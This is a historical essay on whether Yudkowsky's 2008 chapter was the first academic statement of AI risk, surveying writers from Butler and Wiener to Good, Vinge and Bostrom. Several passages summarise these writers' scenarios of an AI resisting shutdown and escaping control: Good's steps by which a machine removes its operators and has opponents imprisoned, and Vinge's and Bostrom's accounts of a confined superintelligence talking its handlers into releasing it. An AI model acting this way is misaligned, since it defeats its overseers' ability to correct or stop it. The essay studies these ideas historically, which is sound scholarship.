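# Was Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter the first academic statement of AI risk?

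## The 2008 chapter and three meanings of "first"

AI risk, in the strong sense, is the danger that highly capable machines escape human control and cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Writers have voiced versions of this worry since the nineteenth century. Organised research on it began much later, and accounts of its origins often lead back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher. His main academic publication on the danger is "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Oxford University Press, 2008).

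In March 2023, editors at *Time* magazine described Yudkowsky as "widely regarded as a founder of the field". People who praise Yudkowsky in this way seldom name a text. Those looking for one tend to pick the 2008 chapter, and some call it the first academic statement of AI risk without much evidence. Yudkowsky's reputation also seems to depend partly on readers not knowing about earlier writers. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the historical survey *AI Risk and Opportunity: Humanity's Efforts So Far* reported, half in jest, that it had cut their "hero worship" of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 per cent.

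### The book, the author and the dates

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Milan Cirkovic, of the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade, conceived the book in 2004. They wanted to introduce educated non-specialists to very large dangers of every kind, from volcanoes to nuclear war. They deliberately defined a global catastrophic risk loosely, as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. Ten million deaths would qualify, but ten thousand would not. Existential risks are the subset that threaten to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically reduce its quality of life. Yudkowsky's chapter is about a risk in this most severe class.

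His chapter is number 15, in the part on risks from unintended consequences. It comes between a survey of pandemics and an essay on particle accelerators by the Nobel-winning physicist Frank Wilczek. Yudkowsky also wrote chapter 5, on the biases that distort people's judgement of such risks. Introducing the AI chapter, the editors wrote that AI was not an imminent risk and that its seriousness was more disputed than that of pandemics, but that in the long run it was arguably "the main challenge" to humanity's future.

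Most contributors held university posts, but Yudkowsky had no such post and no degree. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit in Palo Alto that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book did get outside scrutiny, since the editors thank the physicist Cosma Shalizi for a close critical reading of an entire draft.

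The text took more than two years to reach print. On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky sent several mailing lists a message titled *Two draft papers*, in which he offered both chapters for comment and asked readers to report gross mistakes (Yudkowsky, 2006). In the next draft, dated 31 August, he wrote that he knew of no major works to cite as of January 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006). That sentence is missing from the printed book, which instead has the phrase "this writing in 2007". The book was launched in Oxford on 17 July 2008. Yudkowsky (2007) labels the free copy on his website a draft, and the institute's Chinese translation, *人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素*, is dated August 2006, so many readers know the chapter in a form that Oxford never printed.

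### The argument of the chapter

Yudkowsky starts from human error, writing that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". He adds that analysts of AI risk have no statistical record to work from, as they do for asteroid strikes, and no well-confirmed physical model, as they do for accelerator accidents.

The first error he discusses is anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting humanlike traits in things that are not human. He explains it through genetics. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently, only one organism in 1,024 will have all ten. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only from parts that nearly every member of a sexually reproducing species already shares. This is why human minds have so much in common, and why people can predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place.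 The method fails for minds of a different design, but people still use it. The psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil gave subjects stories about a computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. The subjects still pictured it in strongly human terms, even though they believed it was nothing like a human.

Yudkowsky uses "artificial intelligence" to refer to an enormous space of possible minds, in which all of humanity occupies a tiny dot. Two AI designs could differ more than a person differs from a petunia, so nobody can predict what "AIs" in general will do. Engineers face a milder form of this problem, because no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program performs even simple multiplication. They still build reliable multiplying chips by choosing designs they understand. In one of Yudkowsky's paths to catastrophe, researchers combine working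 algorithms without understanding why the whole system works, and assume the result will be friendly.

People also underestimate intelligence itself. The word brings to mind the gap between Einstein and a village idiot, which is tiny compared with the gap that matters, between humans and mice. Guns are a product of intelligence, so they don't show that intelligence is powerless against weapons.

A machine's power does not determine what it will do with that power. Yudkowsky calls neglecting this point the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. In his example, someone reasons that because a superintelligence (Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning skips the question of whether the machine would want to bake them. He finds the same fallacy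 in the claim that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity and in the claim that it would cure diseases.

Yudkowsky considers even "wanting" too human a word, so he replaces it with the more general idea of an optimization process, a system that "hits small targets in large search spaces". Almost no arrangement of a Toyota Corolla's atoms would make a working car, so whatever produced the Corolla must have searched powerfully for something specific. Natural selection also counts as an optimization process, though it has no mind. One can often predict where such a process will end up without predicting its steps, just as a visitor being driven to the airport by a local friend knows the destination but can't guess the turns. The outcome a superintelligent machine brings about would therefore depend on its target.

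Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI built with motives that benefit humans, and for the body of knowledge needed to build one. He had already used the term in 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The 2008 chapter answers a common objection, that a sufficiently capable AI would rewrite its own code and remove whatever its makers had put there. Yudkowsky replies that this is the cheesecake fallacy again. He would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he does not now want people to die, and a machine with good motives would have the same reason to keep them. An AI could still alter itself by mistake. To address this risk, he points to chip designers, who combine human guidance with machine-checked proofs to verify circuits of 155 million transistors, and suggests that an AI might check its own changes in a similar way. He does not develop the suggestion, and it shows only that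 the objection is not decisive, not that the problem has a solution.

Yudkowsky's chapter describes two ways attempts at Friendly AI can go wrong. One is philosophical failure, which means building the wrong thing, so that even success helps nobody. His example is a programmer who writes a favourite political system into the machine. The early communists sincerely expected communism to make people happier, but they were factually wrong. An AI with communism fixed in its code as a goal could not correct that mistake, because its makers would have programmed in the means, communism, instead of the end, people's happiness.

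Technical failure means that code doesn't do what its makers believed it would. Yudkowsky tells a story, which he warns may be apocryphal, about a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It classified the researchers' photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the scenes without tanks on sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He applies the lesson to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested training machines to recognise human happiness in faces and voices, then making that happiness their goal. A weak machine could score well only by pleasing people. A very powerful one might find that tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces satisfy the same recogniser, and fill the galaxy with them. The system would therefore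 pass every test while its programmers could still correct it, and the failure would appear only after they had lost that ability.

Before the book appeared, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky in *Reply to AIRisk* of confusing reinforcement learning, which is only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. Yudkowsky added a footnote to the printed text acknowledging the exchange and describing Hibbard's design, in which people's expressions of agreement keep correcting the machine's definition of happiness. The complaint about the tank story is fair, but it is a weaker objection to the underlying worry, because a machine strong enough to tamper with a recogniser of happiness might also be able to tamper with the expressions of agreement.

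The later sections discuss speed. An AI that can improve its own design becomes better at improving it, and the cycle repeats. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from Yudkowsky's own institute by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credits this idea to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Such a machine could design still better machines, leading to runaway improvement that Good called an "intelligence explosion".

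Yudkowsky's addition is a comparison with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago squash court on 2 December 1942. What counts in a reactor is k, the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. Below one, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's pile k reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes:

1.0006¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 2, with about 1,200 generations of neutrons in two minutes.

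The physicists added material slowly and steadily, but the pile's behaviour changed abruptly. An AI in which each improvement leads on average to 1.0006 further improvements would likewise differ in kind from one in which it leads to 0.9994. The comparison makes a threshold easy to imagine, but it does not show where the threshold lies or whether AI research will reach one. Fermi could measure k, whereas Yudkowsky concedes that he has no precise calculation. He presents sharp jumps as his opinion and as the prudent assumption for a designer to make.

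On that assumption, the makers cannot rely on watching the machine against its will, rewriting it, threatening it with force, or using a reward button that a smarter machine could seize. They need an AI that does not want to do harm, and they need it before general AI exists. Yudkowsky thinks faster computers make the problem worse, because they let people build AI with less understanding and do nothing to make it Friendly.

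In Yudkowsky's account, an AI could harm people without hating them. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year's worth of thinking every 31 seconds. If it also gained fast tools, such as molecular manufacturing, it could rearrange matter to serve its goal, including people, who are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

He sorts strategies by how many people must cooperate. He considers plans that need everyone hopeless, and says plans that need a majority take decades and work only if a lone defector cannot cause a global disaster. That leaves local plans, which a single well-funded group could carry out. If the first AI to cross some key threshold can block all later ones, someone has to get Friendly AI right once, on the first attempt. He prefers to prepare for this hard case, reasoning that a design safe under extreme conditions should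 also be safe under mild ones. A Friendly AI could also help with nearly every other risk in the book, which is the "positive" factor in the chapter's title.

### Three claims and four tests

"First academic statement" can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

- Claim A: the chapter was the first warning of AI risk in an academic venue. An academic venue is a scholarly journal, a conference proceedings or an edited scholarly volume, whatever the author's own post or degree.
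- Claim B: it was the first full academic argument for AI risk, as opposed to a remark or a passing prediction.
- Claim C: it was the founding text, the one from which later researchers took their problem, their vocabulary or their programme of work.

Claim A is the easiest to refute, since one earlier passage of a few sentences is enough. Refuting it does not refute claim B, because a full argument can come long after the first warning. Claim C does not depend on dates in the same way, because a field can grow out of a late text while earlier ones go unread. The evidence has to come from what later authors read and used.

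A work counts as "full" under Claim B if it meets four tests. It must be mainly about the danger and describe a mechanism by which capable machines would come to do catastrophic harm. It must also explain why simple control, such as switching the machine off or giving it rules, would fail, and say what people should do.

The chapter meets all four tests, some better than others. The mechanism it describes combines self-improvement with a badly chosen target, and its treatment of control is detailed. Its advice is thinner, since Yudkowsky says which problem to solve and in what order but offers little on how to solve it. The objection that the tests are tailored to the chapter has some merit, but they cover only what an ordinary treatment of asteroid strikes would contain, namely what the hazard is, how it does damage, why present defences fall short and what to do instead. An edited volume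 from a university press qualifies as an academic venue, and the author's lack of a degree does not affect that. The chapter dates from 2008, when it reached academic print, and its rivals must also be dated by their academic publication.

### Butler in 1863 and Turing in 1951

Two early texts illustrate the definitions. The English writer Samuel Butler, then farming sheep in New Zealand, published "Darwin among the Machines" in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. Butler argued that machines, which humans were breeding, were evolving far faster than animals or plants, and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He proposed that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them".

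Butler's piece does surprisingly well on the four tests. It is about the danger throughout. Its mechanism is evolutionary, and people's growing dependence on machines takes the place of Yudkowsky's self-improvement. It also addresses control, since Butler says that if people cannot give up their machines, this proves that their servitude has already begun. The catastrophe he foresees is comfortable subjection rather than extinction, but a permanent loss of humanity's standing is close enough to count. How seriously he meant it is harder to say. Because the piece appeared in a newspaper and not an academic venue, it is a counterexample only to looser versions of claims A and B that leave out the word "academic".

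Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped found computer science, gave a talk in Manchester in 1951 titled "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". Most of it defends the possibility of thinking machines and discusses how to educate them. Near the end, Turing says that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", since the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concludes that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

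Turing's talk gives the danger only a few closing sentences. It barely sketches a mechanism, doesn't explain why control would fail and offers no advice, so it isn't a full argument and does little to undermine claim B. It is a bigger problem for claim A. The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* published the talk only in 1996, so under the rule about print it cannot count as an academic warning from 1951, but 1996 is still twelve years before the chapter. Someone defending claim A could reply that the journal was printing a historical document and that Turing sounds more amused than alarmed. That reply has some force against Turing, but it would have none against a scientist who set out the danger in a scholarly publication of the time.

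## Whether it was the first academic warning: 1959 to 1974

Norbert Wiener was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. On 27 December 1959 he lectured in Chicago at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association's journal, *Science*, printed a version of the lecture on 6 May 1960.

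### Wiener in *Science*, and Samuel's reply

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it does. Wiener argued that machines already worked so much faster than people that someone watching one might understand what it was doing only after it had finished, when criticism could no longer help.

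Machines had also begun to learn. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move using fixed weights for pieces, mobility and so on. A learning program adjusts the weights to fit the past games that ended in a win. Wiener reported that checkers programs of this kind could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that these programs had escaped their makers' complete control, and that the designers of such machines lose sight of many of the steps that lead to a decision.

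An off switch solves this problem only if the operator knows when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the body sends no signals about its position. He wrote that with a machine that handles data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

The machine carries out its instructions literally until someone stops it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. His graver example was nuclear war. A learning machine in charge of the missiles would have to train on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might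 win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Yudkowsky illustrated the same mistake on a larger scale 48 years later, with a galaxy of tiny smiling faces.

The article is just under four pages long, and nearly all of it is about danger. The long passages on checkers and chess support the argument, and only the last few paragraphs discuss scientists' responsibilities. Wiener also compared machines to slaves, whom their owners want to be both clever and obedient. He thought nobody could be completely both, and that the machine dominance Butler had foreseen came nearer as machines improved.

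AI risk does not require superintelligence, so Wiener's warning can count even though he expected the brain to stay ahead of his machines at some level for a long time. He gave reasons to think that speed and learning might be enough to make them dangerous.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History reprints the core of the reply in *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer laid down. He argued that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

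This argument works better against Wiener's comparison with slaves than against the rest of his article. Wiener's bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he specified. Wiener was also worried about subsidiary intentions, because they are steps that nobody chose individually and that people may not have time to check. Samuel's own program was awkward for his argument. Michie (1973) pointed out in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* that the program had learned to play far better than Samuel himself, and that this had helped to discredit the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in".

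Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published in a social science journal, Samuel (1962) wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener in later life had an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and called these fears largely unjustified. He was judging by the computers of 1981, which were too weak to test the fear either way. He also noted that in 1952 Wiener had seen no great harm in computers. Wiener's views did shift, but he had raised the alarm before 1960. In a 1949 draft for *The New York Times*, he warned that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to have asked. The paper never ran the draft, but the newsletter Pessimists Archive reproduces it.

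The exchange is strong evidence against claim A. By the end of 1960, a leading scientific journal had published both a warning about machines beyond human control and an expert's attempt to refute it.

### Good's lecture, essay and paper

In June 1959, half a year before Wiener's lecture, I. J. Good gave a research lecture at IBM. He worked for Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service, and had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) discussed perceptrons, early artificial neural networks that could learn to recognise simple patterns, and other routes to intelligent machines. On page 17, Good wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He predicted that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would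 no longer need to work. He wrote that whether this led to a utopia or "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

Good describes a more extreme catastrophe than Wiener does, and his remedy is closer to Friendly AI, but he gives the subject only a short passage. IBM also printed the lecture in its own research report series, which is not an academic venue, so the lecture does not count against claim A.

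Good returned to the subject in 1962 in "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", an essay in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited. The documentary maker James Barrat quotes a passage from it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. In that passage, Good says that intelligent machines would need to offer political and economic advice to make up for the problems their own existence had caused. He names overpopulation, because the machines would have eliminated disease, and unemployment, because they would have designed efficient robots. These are serious social problems but not a loss of control, so the passage adds little to the case against claim A. Barrat dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good's talks that year, but the IBM lecture shows that Good already had it in 1959.

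The famous version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a series of edited scholarly volumes, when Good was at Oxford. Writers give it several dates. Good completed a first draft in April 1963 and the final version in May 1964, and flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* uses the later year. The volume carries a 1965 copyright notice but probably reached libraries some time after that date, and some bibliographies list the paper as Good (1966). Even the 1966 date is more than four decades before Yudkowsky's chapter.

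The argument for an intelligence explosion takes Good only a few sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
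5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step has a gap. A machine that designs better than people do can build better machines than people can, but it does not follow that it can build a machine better than itself. One can fill the gap by adding that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer should be able to design a better one.

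The fourth step needs a stronger assumption, because an explosion requires the improvements to keep coming without shrinking too fast. Suppose the first redesign adds an amount *g* to the machine's intelligence, and each later redesign adds *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is less than one, the total gain can never exceed

*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + … = *g* / (1 − *r*).

If *r* is one half, all the redesigns together add only twice as much as the first. If *r* is one or more, the total grows without limit. Whether *r* reaches one is close to the question Yudkowsky later raised with his comparison to a nuclear reactor. Good assumes that it does when he writes "unquestionably".

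The argument also depends on someone building the first machine. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century.

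### Is the 1965 paper a warning?

People usually cite Good's paper as the early statement of the danger, but it is hardly a warning. Its first sentence urges people to build the machine soon: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Most of the paper is about how to build it. Good modifies a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which groups of brain cells that fire together become linked, and uses it to explain memory and meaning in brains and in future machines. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, notes that Good mentions that the human race could become redundant, but counts the paper among those that touched only briefly on social implications.

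Barrat observes that people who quote the paper nearly always leave out its opening sentence and the proviso that the machine be docile. Leaving out the opening sentence makes Good seem more worried than he was, and leaving out the proviso makes him seem not to have been worried at all. The proviso is disturbing because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. He complained that writers seldom made the point outside science fiction, but he did not say what would happen if the machine were not docile.

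Good later became much more pessimistic. In a private autobiographical note written for a computing award in 1998, he said he now suspected that "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction", and that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. But the later note does not make the 1965 paper a warning. A defender of claim A could reasonably dismiss a case against it that rested on that paper alone.

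The defender would have more trouble with Good's next article on the subject, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), which appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. By then Good was a professor of statistics at Virginia Tech. Luke Muehlhauser, who was running Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, quotes the relevant passages at length in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

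Good considered the suggestion that people should stand ready to switch off the machine's power, and explained how the machine could get round it:

- It recommends who should be appointed as its operators and advises paying them well.
- It chooses older men, who do not worry about losing their jobs.
- It replaces the operators with robots, so that nobody is left to switch it off.
- It has its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

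The machine starts by giving advice, which is what people built it to do, and no step requires it to use force against its operators. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians. He worried that the machine would make sure people never used the switch, whereas Wiener had worried that they would not know when to use it.

Good also argued that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its effects would be so enormous that it was not too early to consider it. He called for an association to study the matter and hoped that by 1980 people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards". He said this was his main reason for raising the subject.

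The danger is still only one of several topics in the article's 13 pages. Good also reviews the history of computers, sorts them into thirteen generations, of which the last five had yet to arrive, and proposes a scheme for "press-button peace" through computerised cooperation between countries. Oddly, he also wrote that if machines without consciousness replaced humanity, the resulting "zombie world" would have a utility of zero, which he preferred to the negative utility of societies where most people live in misery. The article is still a warning, because Good described machines outwitting their operators and the human race dying out, and he asked researchers to work on safeguards.

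### The meeting at Lake Como

Nobody founded the association Good had proposed, but his friend Donald Michie soon arranged the kind of meeting it might have held. Michie had worked with Good at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, and now directed the machine-intelligence department at Edinburgh. In June 1972 he brought ten men together for five days at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Nine were from machine intelligence and computing, including John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. The tenth was a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a lay assessor. The papers Michie chose for the group included Good's 1965 paper.

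Powell reconstructed the meeting from archives and found that the participants readily predicted risks. An unpublished outline by one of them, Cordell Green, lists "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", automated city networks that disregard human values, help for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. In a questionnaire, Michie asked the participants about, among other things, the risk of an ultimate takeover by machines.

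They were much less willing to act. McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate". The group suggested some countermeasures, mostly technical, such as research on programs that could understand other programs. But in its signed conclusion it committed nobody to further work and said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Michie tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and failed each time for lack of money and participants.

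Powell calls the claim that it was too early disingenuous. The argument is convincing in McCarthy's case, because he was happy to predict that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies, so he could hardly object to forecasts in general. The evidence about Michie is more circumstantial. As a government-backed review by the mathematician James Lighthill was about to threaten his funding, his plans for the meeting grew from a list of threats into a balance of threats and benefits. Powell suggests that the review caused this change, which is plausible, but Michie's repeated attempts to continue the discussion show that he was not only protecting his budget.

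Michie's own account can count as an academic warning because he published it in *Nature* in February 1973, whereas Green's outline stayed in the archives. Most of the article reviews technical progress in games, language and robotics, but near the end Michie reports the working party's concern that city dwellers might come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. He also gives the results of a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about machines ultimately taking over human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Michie does not say how many people answered, and he presents the poll as a record of subjective opinion. Even so, it shows that many specialists took the possibility seriously by 1973.

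The idea also reached scholars outside computing. In *The Ignorance Explosion*, published in the arts and science journal *Leonardo*, Lukasiewicz (1974) repeated Good's thought that human survival may depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but added that the machine might instead "take over and render the human race redundant". He thought people had little hope of predicting which would happen. The passage Muehlhauser quotes does not explain how a takeover would happen or how to prevent it, but claim A requires neither explanation.

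### The answer on claim A

Claim A is false. Wiener's 1960 article appeared in one of the world's most prominent scientific journals 48 years before Yudkowsky's chapter. Good's 1970 article, published 38 years before the chapter, would qualify even if a warning had to involve both machines more intelligent than people and the end of the human race. That stricter standard would exclude Wiener's article and perhaps Good's 1965 paper.

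Muehlhauser had good reason to favor Yudkowsky, but in his timeline he treats the 2008 chapter as a later discussion of ideas he traces to 1947, 1959 and 1970. He also leaves out Wiener, whose article is the earliest clear counterexample.

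## Whether it was the first full academic argument: 1990 to 2008

Yudkowsky came close to making claim B himself. In the draft sentence that was dropped from the printed Oxford book, he wrote that as far as he could tell there were "no existing major works to cite (as of January 2006)". In the same draft, he reported "virtually no discussion" of the subject in the technical literature. The dropped sentence is still worth testing, because he had searched the literature and described what he found.

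In the same draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) reported that his search had found mostly short, non-technical papers that were unconnected and had no reference in common except the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov invented for a 1942 story. In a footnote he noted one exception, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose roughly three pages on the ethics and risks of AI mentioned Good's intelligence explosion. He blamed the general neglect on embarrassment, because AI researchers had broken so many promises that they avoided talking about human-level machines, and anyone who worked on making such machines safe seemed to be boasting of being able to build one.

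Yudkowsky cites several of claim B's rivals, but mostly for other purposes. He cites Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper for the remark that a future with smarter-than-human minds would be different in kind, Bostrom's 1998 paper for a point about the computing power of molecular machines, and Bostrom's paper on existential risks for a definition. He treats only Hibbard's 2001 article as a plan for making superintelligent machines safe, and he uses it as an example of failure. He doesn't cite Bostrom's 2003 paper on exactly this problem, which is odd because Bostrom was editing the book and Yudkowsky thanks him for comments on the draft.

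### De Garis and Vinge

Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains, called an ultraintelligent machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, published in *AI Magazine*, de Garis (1989) predicted that within two human generations researchers would have learned to use computers with as many artificial neurons as the brain has neurons, and that global politics would then center on who or what was to be the dominant species on the planet. He called for a world conference on the question. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in May 1989 and published in the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*, de Garis (1990) presented the same prospect to philosophers as a moral dilemma.

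The article is about the danger, and it appeared in a scholarly journal 18 years before Yudkowsky's chapter. De Garis also advised holding the debate before the machines arrived. He is less convincing on how the harm would come about. In both abstracts he goes straight from brain-sized computers to a contest for dominance without giving the machines a motive, an error Yudkowsky calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. De Garis therefore has a good claim to an early academic treatment of AI risk, but a weak claim to the first full argument.

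*Just Another Artifact*, a 1998 paper on AI ethics, refers readers to de Garis's article for a summary of fears of machine conquest in scientific writing, so at least some AI researchers knew that such writing existed.

Vinge was a professor at San Diego State University and a science fiction novelist. He presented *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and NASA printed it in the proceedings. He argued that technology was about to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He expected this within thirty years. Computers might become intelligent by themselves, or people might use computers or biology to improve their own minds.

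Vinge quoted Good's 1965 argument and complained that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He named humanity's physical extinction as one possible outcome and thought others might be worse, given how people treat animals.

Vinge's best passage is about control. Muehlhauser quotes it in his timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, as the first statement that physical confinement is unlikely to hold a superintelligence. Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of their own time, Vinge argues, the captive could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, ten years of planning would take about five minutes of the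 masters' time. But the captive would still learn new facts only as fast as the masters supplied them, so even this huge advantage in planning does not make escape certain.

Vinge also considered building rules into the machine, as in Asimov's stories. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than one without them, and that competition would favour the dangerous version. He preferred to make people more intelligent by linking them more closely with computers, so that humans would take part in the change.

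Vinge therefore explains why control would fail and says what people might do. He also explains how machine intelligence would grow, but not how it would come to cause harm. His comparison with animals gives a reason for worry, because the strong often treat the weak badly, but it does not explain what a machine would be trying to achieve when it killed people. The paper is also about the end of the human era in general, including versions Vinge found attractive. It meets two of the four tests clearly and the other two only in part.

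### Bostrom's papers and the books on extinction

Bostrom published three relevant papers before the Oxford volume. The first, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), estimates the computing power of the brain and when hardware will match it. Muehlhauser leaves it out of his timeline because it is a forecast.

The second, *Existential Risks* (2002), appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, though Yudkowsky's draft dates it to 2001. Bostrom lists ways humanity might destroy itself or ruin its prospects, including "badly programmed superintelligence". In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom explains the error as promoting a subgoal to a final goal. The mechanism is clear and the catastrophe is about as large as possible, but the entry is one paragraph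 in a long list that also covers nuclear war and engineered diseases.

General books on human extinction also discussed AI, but each gave it only a few pages among many other disasters. The philosopher John Leslie, in *The End of the World* (1996), counted computers among the man-made dangers, partly because they might replace people. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees repeated Good's idea that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans make. The judge Richard Posner, in *Catastrophe* (2004), considered robots that might have as little regard for people as people have for other primates. These books show that the idea was respectable by 2004.

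Bostrom's third paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is a much stronger candidate for the first full argument. It came out in 2003 in a volume of conference papers on decision-making in humans and machines. Bostrom argued that superintelligence "would not be just another technological development", because it would do scientific research with superhuman efficiency and so bring explosive progress in every field. He also argued that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its designers would choose its original goals, and the first superintelligence might be so powerful that nobody could stop it from pursuing them.

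Bostrom then explained that confinement might fail, because a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only by text, might still persuade its handlers to let it out. He concluded that the best protection was to give it philanthropic goals from the start. A machine with such goals would have no reason to discard them, just as a real friend would not want to become someone who would hurt you. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2008 with his example of a pill that makes people enjoy murder.

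In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom describes two ways of failing to give a superintelligence "the supergoal of philanthropy". Its creators might deliberately build it to serve a small group instead of humanity in general, or well-meaning programmers might make a mistake. He illustrates the second with his now famous example of a machine whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. The machine does this without hostility to people, because its goal takes no account of them.

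He also argued that if both superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology were coming anyway, it would be better to face superintelligence first. A friendly superintelligence could help with other dangers, including nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky devotes a section of his 2006 draft to the same argument.

This paper meets all four tests. Bostrom treats the choice of goals as the central issue because a wrong choice could be fatal. He also discusses benefits, including the end of disease and a life of "joyful game-playing", so one could object that the paper is about ethics in general and not mainly about danger. But Yudkowsky's chapter also discusses benefits and has the word "positive" in its title, so the same objection would count against Yudkowsky's chapter too.

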